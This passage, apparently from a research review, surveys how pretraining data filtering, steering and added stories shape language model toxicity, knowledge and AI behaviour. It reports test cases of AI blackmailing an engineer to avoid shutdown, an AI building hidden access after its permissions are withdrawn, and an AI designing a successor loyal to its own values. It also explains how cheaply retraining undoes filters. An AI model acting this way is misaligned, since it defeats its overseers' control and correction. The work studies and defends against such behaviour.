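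The 10% figure therefore won't necessarily suit other models, and the researchers say that anyone using the method should find the best share by experiment. The effect may also depend on the amount of toxic text rather than its share. Merullo and colleagues' thresholds were numbers of occurrences, and they held at very different points in training. If toxicity works the same way, a large corpus might contain enough abuse without any being added, even after heavy filtering. The 10% model trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan posts, and a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain that much abuse if only 0.02% of it were abusive.

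### Toxicity or the style of 4chan

Besides abuse, the 4chan posts added several billion tokens of slang, short replies and arguments about politics to the models' training data. The extra training alone probably doesn't explain the results, since the model with 10% 4chan posts was slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text. But the researchers didn't train a comparison model on the same amount of inoffensive forum chat, so they can't separate the effects of toxicity and the forum's style.

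The style could matter because it makes abuse easy to distinguish from other text. In this corpus, most of the abuse came from a single board with its own vocabulary. A model could learn one direction that represents "text from that board", and a developer who steered away from it would also remove most of the abuse. On the wider web, abuse also appears in novels, court reports and polite letters. A slur such as the invented "drusk" would then appear in many styles, and it might be harder for a model to separate abuse from the harmless text around it.

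Replacing some of the clean text with 4chan posts, instead of adding the posts to it, would test filtering more closely. Developers who filter usually have a fixed training budget and replace toxic documents with other text, as Chen, Tucker and colleagues did when they removed information about weapons. The Harvard team sensibly kept the clean text constant so that losing some of it couldn't explain any harm, but they didn't repeat the steering tests with models trained on equal amounts of text.

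Perspective API was also the only tool used to score the corrected models' output. If steering or DPO taught a model to express the same contempt more politely, its toxicity score would fall, although readers might find the text just as hateful. Once Jigsaw closes the service, other researchers won't be able to repeat the scoring with it, but they could rescore saved continuations with a different classifier or human readers, which would be more informative.

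### Evidence from other models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a larger model or another source of toxic text. Other research supports some steps of the argument. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering is more reliable for concepts where examples with and without the concept produce clearly separate activity in the model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 24 groups of concepts. Simple steering worked when a concept could be read linearly, and no steering method could work when the model didn't represent the concept at all. Neither paper tested whether adding examples of a concept to pretraining makes its representation clearer.

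Larger models may represent toxicity in a more complicated way. When Atil and colleagues trained probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the toxicity directions at different layers mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5. A developer who steered every layer along one direction would miss much of the concept. The Harvard team's method avoids this problem by finding a separate direction for each attention head.

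Added toxic text could also be less useful for larger models. Liu and colleagues found that in real models with up to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between the directions for different tokens is roughly inversely proportional to the model's width. A wide model might therefore keep toxicity apart from other concepts without extra toxic examples. However, their toy-model results suggest that the rarest features can keep large overlaps even as a model widens, and a strict filter would make toxicity one of the rarer concepts.

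Post-training may produce some of the separation by itself. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, 2026) looked for parameters that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for harmless tasks. In models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, they set between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000 parameters to zero. The models then produced far fewer harmful answers when attacked, yet could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Zeroing parameters chosen using malware requests also reduced hate speech.

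Harmful and harmless abilities were much harder to separate in base models. Across versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the separation grew during post-training, especially after preference training. So developers may not need to add abusive text to the corpus to get a model that recognises abuse but rarely writes it. However, Orgad and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining data, and all their models had probably been trained on plenty of harmful text. They also found that further training on harmful examples largely restored the ability they had removed.

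In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran an experiment closer to Harvard's. They took a partly trained model with a billion parameters and changed only the last 500 million tokens of its pretraining. One version received ordinary web text, and another received harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers, together with criticism of them. After identical fine-tuning, the two versions refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then reduced the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the version given web text and by 24.0 points in the version given harmful scenarios.

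This supports the Harvard team's claim that pretraining can change how a model responds to later training, even when tests beforehand show no difference. It doesn't show that raw abuse has the same effect, since the harmful text came with criticism. The protection also appeared only when this text came at the end of pretraining. Both experiments used DPO with the same collection of preference pairs, UltraFeedback. It made the models trained on 4chan posts less toxic, but it made Lu and colleagues' models less likely to refuse harmful requests. A developer who measures only toxicity or only refusals could miss a problem with the other.

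*IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that is nearly the opposite of adding toxic text. It estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. The paper reports up to ten times less toxicity than in models trained without it, and up to three times less than with DPO and another common technique. If these results hold when both approaches use the same models and tests, suppressing toxic tokens might work better than adding 4chan posts and correcting the model afterwards, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

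Fine-tuning and DPO change a model's parameters, but prompting and steering don't. A model pretrained with 4chan posts and corrected only by prompting or steering is therefore less toxic than a clean model only while the prompt or steering is in place. Anyone who can run the model without them gets the more abusive base model, which scores 49.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 41.4 for the clean one. A user with access to the model's internal activity could also reverse the steering, and the clearer toxicity direction that helps a developer suppress abuse would probably help that user increase it.

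## Removing medical knowledge, and whether the model can still recognise it

Toxicity filters made models worse at recognising abuse, and models that had read little of it seemed harder to correct. In 2026, Rathi and Radford removed medical text instead and found nearly the opposite. Their most thoroughly filtered model did no better than guessing on medical exams and gave absurd answers about common illnesses. Yet they could still tell from its internal activity when it was reading about medicine, and it learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model did. Of the filtering experiments, this is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a model must meet bad material to recognise it.

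The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and the study of viruses as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare. They wanted the models to keep their knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, so any loss there would show that the filter had removed too much.

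### Removing documents or single tokens

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on a collection of educational web pages. To filter single tokens, they had to identify the medical ones, which a word list can't do reliably because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. They used an existing model whose internal activity other researchers had broken down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a particular topic. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated one of them at all. With the second rule, the medical label covers all of "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus.

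The researchers compared three ways of filtering. A travel diary might contain the sentence "After lunch the nurse changed his catheter and we drove home", in which the classifier marks "changed his catheter" as medical.

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | The whole sentence, because the diary isn't mainly about medicine | The whole sentence |
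| Loss masking | The whole sentence | Everything except "changed his catheter" |
| Token removal | "After lunch the nurse (blank) (blank) (blank) and we drove home" | Everything except the blanks |

With loss masking, the model isn't penalised for failing to predict the medical words, but it can still learn something about them because they help it predict the words that follow. Token removal hides the words from the model but leaves their places marked, like an edition with the indecent words blacked out, whereas the Bowdlers closed up the gaps.

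Document filtering is cruder because it both leaves medical text in and takes other text out. By the classifiers' count, about 77% of documents contained some medical tokens, but the document filter picked out only 18%, so a lot of medical text stayed in the rest. Only half the tokens in the documents it picked out were medical. Even short passages left behind can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents.

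### What the filtered models no longer knew

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so the computation grew with the square of a model's size. A 7,000-fold difference in computation therefore corresponds to roughly an 84-fold difference in size. On medical text, the 1.8-billion-parameter model did about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million parameters. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million.

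The largest models also answered questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. All the models trained on filtered data scored around chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, and no filtering method noticeably lowered scores in other subjects.

Besides the exams, the models answered common health questions from members of the public, and another model judged their answers. The token-filtered models' answers were correct between a tenth and a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model's (the paper gives both figures). The model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism, a form of food poisoning. The model trained with token removal defined a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

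These models were naive in that they answered questions about a subject they had never learned as they would any other question. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a similar gap in a model trained on Classical Chinese. The model's internal activity contained signs of uncertainty, but it never put them into words by itself. If that is typical, developers have to teach a filtered model to respond differently when it doesn't know a subject.

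Filtering had more effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As model size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

Rathi and Radford also tried filtering for only part of training. When they began 40% of the way through, the filter was about ten times less effective, perhaps partly because the late-filtered models had trained on more medical text.

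### Recognising medicine without knowing any

The researchers trained a linear probe on each filtered model, using about two million labelled tokens, to test whether the model could still recognise medical content. These probes were only slightly less accurate than one trained on the unfiltered model. Token filtering made the most difference in the smallest models, and the gap closed as the models grew.

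Refusal training is a better test of whether a model can use what a probe finds. Rathi and Radford had already trained their largest models to chat. They trained these models further to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer everyday requests normally, then tested them on questions that weren't in the training data.

The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of everyday requests. The unfiltered model must therefore have answered at least half the health questions. Loss masking led to slightly fewer refusals of health questions than no filtering. The document-filtered model also did badly, refusing everyday requests almost as often as health questions. Similarly, some people trained to spot false headlines became more sceptical of headlines in general without getting better at telling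 true from false.

The model trained with only some medical text removed did worse than both the unfiltered model and the most strictly filtered one. Rousseau assumed that whoever came nearest to perfect seclusion would get most of the benefit.

The document-filtered model's failure is less certain than the success of token removal. Rathi and Radford repeated the refusal training three times, but they had only one large model for each kind of filter. When they taught the models to refuse with a single symbol instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few everyday requests. Token removal gave the best results with both forms of refusal.

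### Unfamiliar words and familiar words

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the filtered model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't, which doesn't require a concept of medicine.

Suppose someone asks, "How soon can I fly after a pneumothorax?" An unfiltered model might give "pneumothorax" a probability of 0.01 there, for a penalty of 4.6. A model trained with token removal, which has had almost no training on the word, might give it a probability of one in a million, for a penalty of 13.8. These numbers are invented, but a difference like this would be easy to detect. Refusal training could then teach the model to refuse when the penalty is this high, without teaching it what a pneumothorax is.

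Suppose the message is "Nobody would notice if you stopped coming to school." A friend might write it to someone planning a day off, or a bully to a lonely classmate. Every word is common, so a model trained on very little bullying would rate the sentence no less likely than a model trained on a lot. To recognise the cruelty, the model must have learned how people use such sentences on each other, and it would have learned that from the deleted text.

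Similarly, someone who knows no Finnish can tell that a Finnish letter isn't in English, but can't tell whether it is a love letter or a threat. The word "naive" covers both ignorance of a subject and an inability to judge tone or intent, which are different problems.

Several results fit this explanation. Hiding medical words worked better than letting the model read them without training it to predict them, as expected if unfamiliarity is the signal. Document filtering should produce a less clear signal, because medical words still appear in the remaining documents, but the model doesn't learn enough from those documents to understand them.

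If the explanation is right, a model should also have trouble telling one unfamiliar subject from another. The researchers tested this with probes that sorted medical papers into neurology and infectious disease. On models trained with token filtering, the probes could still separate both subjects from non-medical text, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease than on the unfiltered or document-filtered models. This test used only the smallest models, with 61 million parameters. The gap on the easier question closed as models grew, so this one might too.

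Independent evidence suggests that models can detect gaps in their knowledge. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names, such as those of athletes. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" signal in a 2-billion-parameter chat model made it refuse nearly every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Removing the signal sharply reduced refusals. The base model already had these signals, so refusal training seems to have made use of what pretraining had produced.

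Still, unfamiliarity is a poor substitute for recognition when harmless subjects are unfamiliar too. Rathi and Radford tested everyday requests on subjects the models had read about, but not harmless questions on a subject missing from the corpus, such as the parts of a medieval loom. If the model also refused those, it would have learned to avoid unfamiliar words rather than medicine. The invented slur "drusk" raises the same problem. A model that has never seen the word could perhaps learn to flag it, but it might also flag other unfamiliar words, such as the name of an obscure cheese.

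The comparison with toxicity also has a weakness, because Longpre and colleagues deleted whole documents, while the good results for medicine came from removing tokens. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed also generalised badly, so some of the difference between medicine and toxicity may come from the filtering method rather than the subject. Applying every filter to both kinds of text and running the same tests afterwards would separate the two effects.

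### Whether a model must know a thing to refuse it

Rathi and Radford tested Wu's argument, from *Filtering vs finetuning*, that a model should first learn the bad material and then learn how to respond to it.

The argument assumes that a model must recognise a request in order to refuse it, and that it can only recognise what it has learned about. The medical results don't affect the first assumption, but they contradict the second, at least for a subject with its own vocabulary. Wu's own example, however, was a request for an essay defending a racist thesis. Such an essay can be written entirely in ordinary words, so the medical results give little evidence about whether a filtered model would recognise that request.

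A model may also refuse often without refusing well. A pharmacist who won't sell a customer two medicines together can explain why and suggest another. Someone who refuses every question containing a Latin word can't do either, and will also refuse harmless questions about plants. The model trained with token removal was more like the second person, although it didn't refuse ordinary requests.

So far, filtering out a subject has worked better in larger models, although Wu also expected filtering to work less well as models improved. But Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter, or from a few examples in its prompt. The largest models in these scaling tests had 5 billion parameters, far too few to show whether this trend will continue.

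### A larger model without dangerous biology

EleutherAI, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, had already tried filtering out knowledge closer to the real danger. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), they removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models with expert-written questions about fairly harmless facts that a would-be attacker might need.

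The simplest filter deleted any document containing at least two of roughly 6,000 technical terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version used a classifier, only in the last stage of training, to keep documents that merely looked suspicious. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation spent on training.

Testing what the models knew was difficult because anyone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% of the original four-option questions right. The researchers therefore dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. In another test, they hid the options and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer by itself. The filtered models scored at chance on that test.

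General ability hardly changed. The stricter filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam, while the milder one had no notable effect. Because the word filter must have deleted plenty of harmless biology with so little effect, the researchers concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

The researchers also tried replacing the facts instead of only removing them. They used a language model to rewrite biology papers with false content, then added the rewritten papers to the last stage of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. Perhaps the models still learned from these papers what a plausible answer sounds like.

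### How long the ignorance lasts

EleutherAI then retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of paper the filter had removed. The filtered models improved but still did worse than the unfiltered one. Post-training safeguards on unfiltered models failed much sooner, even when the new training text was only Wikipedia articles. Those articles did not restore the missing biology in the filtered models, as we would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

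EleutherAI calls this resistance rather than robustness, and expects that training on enough good data would undo the filter. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computation would cost less than $100 for the *Deep Ignorance* models, given suitable data. Collecting the data may be harder, since EleutherAI's test questions and papers cost more than $200,000 in total to produce. Maiwald and colleagues' own models predict protein sequences instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on others, but retraining reversed the loss for at most about $80.

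An independent repeat of the medical experiment had an even less reassuring result. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of up to a billion parameters and measured how much medical text each filtered model needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. The first three columns of numbers show how much the model's penalty on the correct answer rose compared with no filtering, so a larger number means the model knew less.

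| Method, 1 billion parameters | Medical questions | Biology questions | General questions | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token removal | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a short novel, and the model was pretrained on some 20 billion. This seems to conflict with EleutherAI's result, perhaps because predicting the text of articles isn't the same as answering questions about them. A model may pick up the style of medical journals quickly but need far longer to learn the facts.

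The table also casts some doubt on Rathi and Radford's case for token removal. They found that it removed as much medical knowledge as document filtering, with less damage to biology. Here, with both methods, models lost about a third of a point in biology for every point they lost in medicine. But Glarou and Jaggi didn't compare the two methods at equal medical loss, so this is only a hint.

Suppression did much better. At regular intervals during pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi showed the model some of the removed documents, but only to adjust it so that it predicted them less well. The model then needed about 20 times as much retraining to recover the removed knowledge as it did with document filtering alone.

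### What a prompt can put back

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. EleutherAI wrote 1,000 biology questions from the summaries of scientific papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models scored near chance without the summary, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

The filtered models lacked the facts but could still read and reason about them, so ignorance of a subject is very easy to correct. A hospital could give a filtered model the documents it needs, and EleutherAI suggests that companies could make such documents available only to users they trust. But a model that can search the web may find the same facts by itself. One post-training safeguard stopped models from using the summaries, although retraining could remove it.

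*Deep Ignorance* provides no direct evidence about recognition. EleutherAI didn't train its models to follow instructions or refuse requests, so nobody knows whether they would have refused to answer a dangerous question or answered it as confidently as the model that blamed botulism on social media.

### Knowledge and propensities

EleutherAI proposes a distinction between knowledge and propensities to explain why filtering seems to work for biology but not for toxicity. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. A propensity, such as rudeness or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any exact fact, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. EleutherAI suspects that the need to understand bad behaviour in order to avoid it applies only to propensities.

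This is about what a model does, while Rathi and Radford's explanation is about what it can recognise, but both support filtering out a subject if the model can do without it, and not expecting the same result from filtering out a manner of writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the difference between kinds of harm as an open question, partly because developers disclose so little about their filters.

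In many real requests, the subject doesn't reveal the intention. A question about how a virus spreads through a ventilation system might come from a hospital engineer or from someone planning to hurt people. A model without virology could learn to refuse both, but lacking that knowledge wouldn't help it tell them apart. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses. They suggest offering the public a filtered model and approved users a complete one, which leaves the judgement about intent to whoever approves the users.

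## Removing stories of badly behaved AI, or adding stories of well-behaved AI

EleutherAI suspected that a model can do without dangerous facts but may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of bad behaviour, the kind people fear from AI systems. The web has many stories and essays in which an AI deceives its makers or refuses to be switched off. A model trained on them and then told that it is an AI might behave the same way. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. They tried to prevent it both by removing text about AI and by adding stories in which an AI behaves well.

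### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came in a stage called midtraining, which used better text and some multiple-choice questions. The models differed in what their training text contained about AI:

- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary web text.
- The filtered model trained on text from which a word list had removed most discussion of AI.
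- A third model trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% invented stories of AI behaving badly.
- A fourth trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% invented stories of AI behaving well.

The filter crudely deleted any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "transformer", or that mentioned something like a robot together with a word like "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the main corpus and 7.9% of the midtraining text. One deleted midtraining document was a sober news report about a public meeting on military ethics. The filtered model therefore missed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as the bad examples. The researchers replaced the deleted documents with repeats of others, so the amount of training text stayed the same.

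To test the models, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 short dilemmas, each with a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to follow the developers. The model being tested only picks A or B. It answers each question eight times, with four wordings and both orders of the options, so a model that always picks A scores 50%.

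Other models wrote the stories from the same dilemmas. For each of 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, they wrote roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the good action and about as many in which it takes the bad one. The documents include news reports, lectures, film summaries and passages of science fiction. The other 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, had no matching stories and served as a held-out test.

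The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the bad action. The figures after post-training are for models told "You are an AI assistant", the wording closest to that used before post-training.

| Training text | Matching questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Matching questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
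| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| Bad stories throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
| Good stories throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Bad stories in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 46.8 | 41.3 |
| Bad stories at the very end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Good stories at the very end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 13.5 |

### Filtering helped, and good stories helped more

Before post-training, filtering lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31% on the matching questions and from 40% to 22% on the held-out ones. The filtered model had trained on hardly any text about AI, so perhaps its good choices came from the many texts in which people lie, cheat or keep a promise.

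Adding stories of well-behaved AI lowered the rates much further, to 9% and 6%. Filtering the corpus as well brought them to about 4%, but the filtering made little difference once the models were post-trained. Stories of badly behaved AI had a weaker effect, raising the rate to 51% on the matching questions and leaving it at 40% on the held-out questions. The unfiltered corpus already contained plenty of material about badly behaved AI, so more of it may have added little.

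The filtered model showed some signs of naivety on a personality test. It had to say how an AI would respond to questions such as whether to ruin a rival's business in revenge. Before post-training, it chose manipulative or callous answers more often than the unfiltered model, and its scores were closer to random guessing. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had a poor idea of how an AI ought to behave. Most of these differences disappeared after post-training.

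### After post-training

The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by preference training. The model given bad stories throughout improved the most. Its rate of bad choices on the matching questions fell from 51% to 27%, while the unfiltered model's fell only from 45% to 41%. The filtered model didn't improve, and it became slightly worse on the held-out questions.

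The model trained on the most bad behaviour chose it less often than the ordinary model or the sheltered one, and only the model given good stories did better. These three models ranked in the same order on both sets of questions and with all four instructions the researchers tried, including one that didn't describe the model.

Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest, based on the 4chan experiment, that bad examples early in training may make the behaviour easier for post-training to target, but they didn't look inside the models to check. This also doesn't explain why the model's rate of bad choices had already dropped sharply near the start of midtraining, when it was still training on the same proportion of bad stories. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their set-up that would account for the drop.

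Chance could also have affected the results. Training each model cost about $35,000, so there was only one of each kind, and the error bars reflect only the different ways of asking the questions. The unfiltered model is also a slightly awkward comparison because it was the most likely to choose an option by its position. A model that picks by position half the time and chooses badly on 32% of the other questions will choose badly 41% of the time overall. That makes it look worse than a model that never picks by position and chooses badly on 32% of all questions. This problem doesn't affect the comparison with the filtered model, but the gap there was only 5 to 7 points.

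The post-training was also poorly matched to the test. Its safety examples were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests from users, while the dilemmas were about an AI deceiving people or gaining power. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the model given good stories became slightly worse. It could also explain why the filtered model didn't improve. Post-training about deception might have helped the filtered model a good deal, but nobody has tried it.

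### Bad stories that came late

Stories of badly behaved AI did lasting harm when they appeared only near the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained two more models with 500 million tokens of these stories, about a tenth of what the first model received. One model received them throughout midtraining and the other in a short extra stage after it. Before post-training, these models chose the bad action 67% and 74% of the time. Afterwards they still chose it 47% and 48% of the time, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. With some of the other instructions, the gap was about 10 points.

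Post-training reduced these models' rates by 20 and 26 points, about as much as the 24-point drop for the model given bad stories throughout. They finished worse because they started much higher. This fits the idea that bad examples make a model more correctable, but developers care about the final rate.

The amount of bad text can't explain the difference. The model given bad stories throughout got the same amount in midtraining as one of the late models, plus 5 billion tokens before that, and it finished 20 points better. Plato thought the earliest impressions were the hardest to remove, which would predict the opposite. Locke's fear of a young man meeting every vice within a week fits the result better, although the late models were hardly sheltered, since they had trained on ordinary web text about AI all along.

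Timing mattered less for stories of well-behaved AI. A model trained on them only at the very end of pretraining chose badly 14% of the time after post-training, compared with 12% for a model trained on them throughout. A developer could therefore add them to an existing model without repeating all of pretraining.

### Good stories with a temptation in them

The stories of well-behaved AI also describe the bad behavior that the AI avoids. The instructions for writing them called for an explanation of why the AI took one action and would not take the other. In a typical example, written as a textbook chapter, an AI finds a security gap that would let it keep its access after its permissions are withdrawn. It considers building a hidden way back in, decides against it and reports the gap. The chapter then explains over several paragraphs why building it would have been wrong.

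The bad stories follow the same plan, but the AI makes the opposite choice. Both sets therefore describe both actions, and a model trained on either learns that an AI could build itself a back door. The sets differ in which action the AI takes and how the story justifies it, and that was enough to separate a rate of 9% from one of 51%. Plato similarly allowed poets to show wrongdoing if they judged it correctly.

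The filtered model, by contrast, had seen little of either action. Tice and colleagues suggest that it didn't know the considerations involved, and they connect its weaker result with other research in which models benefited from harmful text rewritten to add context. Their experiment compares training on little text about temptation with training on stories of resisting it, so it provides little evidence about good examples in which no temptation arises.

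In a smaller experiment that comes closer to that, the researchers had out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a friendly AI. *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, gained "a happy and steadfast AI companion". Adding more than 5,000 of these stories in midtraining worked much less well than adding the stories about dilemmas. Stories about kind companions may prepare a model poorly for hard choices. But the novels were also mostly plot and scenery, and they resembled the test questions far less than the dilemma stories did, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

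### What the dilemmas measure

The resemblance between the stories and the questions is also a problem for the main result. A model trained on 2,800 stories of an AI making a particular choice is well prepared for a question about that choice. The held-out questions partly address this, since the good stories worked just as well on them. But the same model wrote those questions, in the same two-option format and on many of the same themes. In the published examples, the good option often includes a drawback ("even though this delay...") and the bad one often includes an excuse. The good stories dwell on accepting such drawbacks, so a model could have learned to prefer that kind of sentence.

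Picking A or B is also very different from acting, but the models were too weak to be tested on long tasks that give an AI an opportunity to cheat. The questions do seem to have fairly clear answers, since GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, chose the bad action less than 1% of the time, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

The good stories didn't protect a model against harmful training later. When the researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sport, each began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The model given good stories and then reckless financial advice recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Further training on harmless material, mostly programming and multiple-choice questions, barely changed the models' rates.

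Bad conduct by an AI also differs from toxic language in ways that limit the comparison. An AI can plan a deception in polite prose, which no toxicity filter would remove. More importantly, stories about AI describe the character that the model is later told to play, while an insult on a forum contains no information about how AI systems behave. Stories of people who are provoked and decline to use a slur might reduce toxic generation, but Tice and colleagues' results don't show that they would.

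### Repeating the experiment with larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same stories on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI, another on as many tokens of stories about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden the stories' effect.

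On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On other tests, that order mostly disappeared. In conversation, the models given good or bad stories both behaved at least as well as the third. The model given good stories was less likely to resort to blackmail, but the one given bad stories did better on questions about people's long-term well-being. In tests where the models carried out tasks and could cheat, they did not differ significantly on average.

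OpenAI suggests that stories of good or bad AI behaviour may both make AI misbehaviour a more prominent subject in the model, so that it learns good conduct faster in later training. That would fit the surprising result for bad stories added throughout pretraining. It fits less well with the lasting harm from bad stories added late, since OpenAI also added its stories late. The company had no firm explanation and noted that 340 million tokens might have been too few.

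Anthropic had better results with documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the character it wants Claude to have, together with stories of admirable AIs. In one test, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the models were falling back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI, probably from science fiction. Training a model on the documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

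The reasons in the examples seemed to matter more than the actions. When Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations in which an AI passed up a chance to do wrong, its rate of bad behaviour fell from 22% to 15%. When the conversations also explained the ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. This may be why stories that discuss the bad action work well, since a story can't explain why an AI rejected an action without mentioning it.

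The two companies' results are hard to compare. Anthropic's documents set out principles, and its reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI used stories about particular dilemmas and then trained for mathematics and code. Neither company tested filtering out text about AI, so only Tice and colleagues have compared adding good examples with removing bad ones.

Later training can also overturn what a model learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about an AI that follows a fair charter instead of seeking profit, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter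 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

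## Keeping harmful text but labelling it

Developers can keep an abusive web page in the corpus and label it as abusive instead of deleting it. Several earlier cases came close to this approach, which we can call labelled exposure. Locke's tutor described vices together with the harm they do, the editor of the Delphin Martial moved the obscene poems to an appendix, and Tice and colleagues' stories paired a bad action with the reasons an AI should reject it.

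### Good tags and bad tags

The simplest label is a tag. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it based on that score. The models trained on all the sentences and their tags. To get harmless text from a trained model, the researchers started it off with the "good" tag.

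Suppose that 10 of every 100 continuations of some opening are abusive, and that the classifier tags 8 of them as bad and everything else as good. An ordinary model would learn to continue the opening with abuse about 10% of the time. A model trained with tags learns separate probabilities for each tag. It trains on 92 continuations tagged as good, 2 of them abusive, so after a good tag it should write abuse about 2.2% of the time. Deleting the 8 abusive continuations would have left the same 92. In principle, then, tags reduce toxic generation about as much as a filter that uses the same classifier on the same sentences, but the model with tags also trains on the 8 continuations that the filter would delete, each tagged as bad.

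In the experiment, tags lowered the average toxicity score of text generated without a prompt from 0.0141 to 0.0011. They also balanced low toxicity and general ability better than filtering did, although the filter in this comparison removed whole documents. As in many of these experiments, the same classifier sorted the training text and graded the results. Adding the tags late in training worked much less well, even for a model that trained with them for about half of its tokens.

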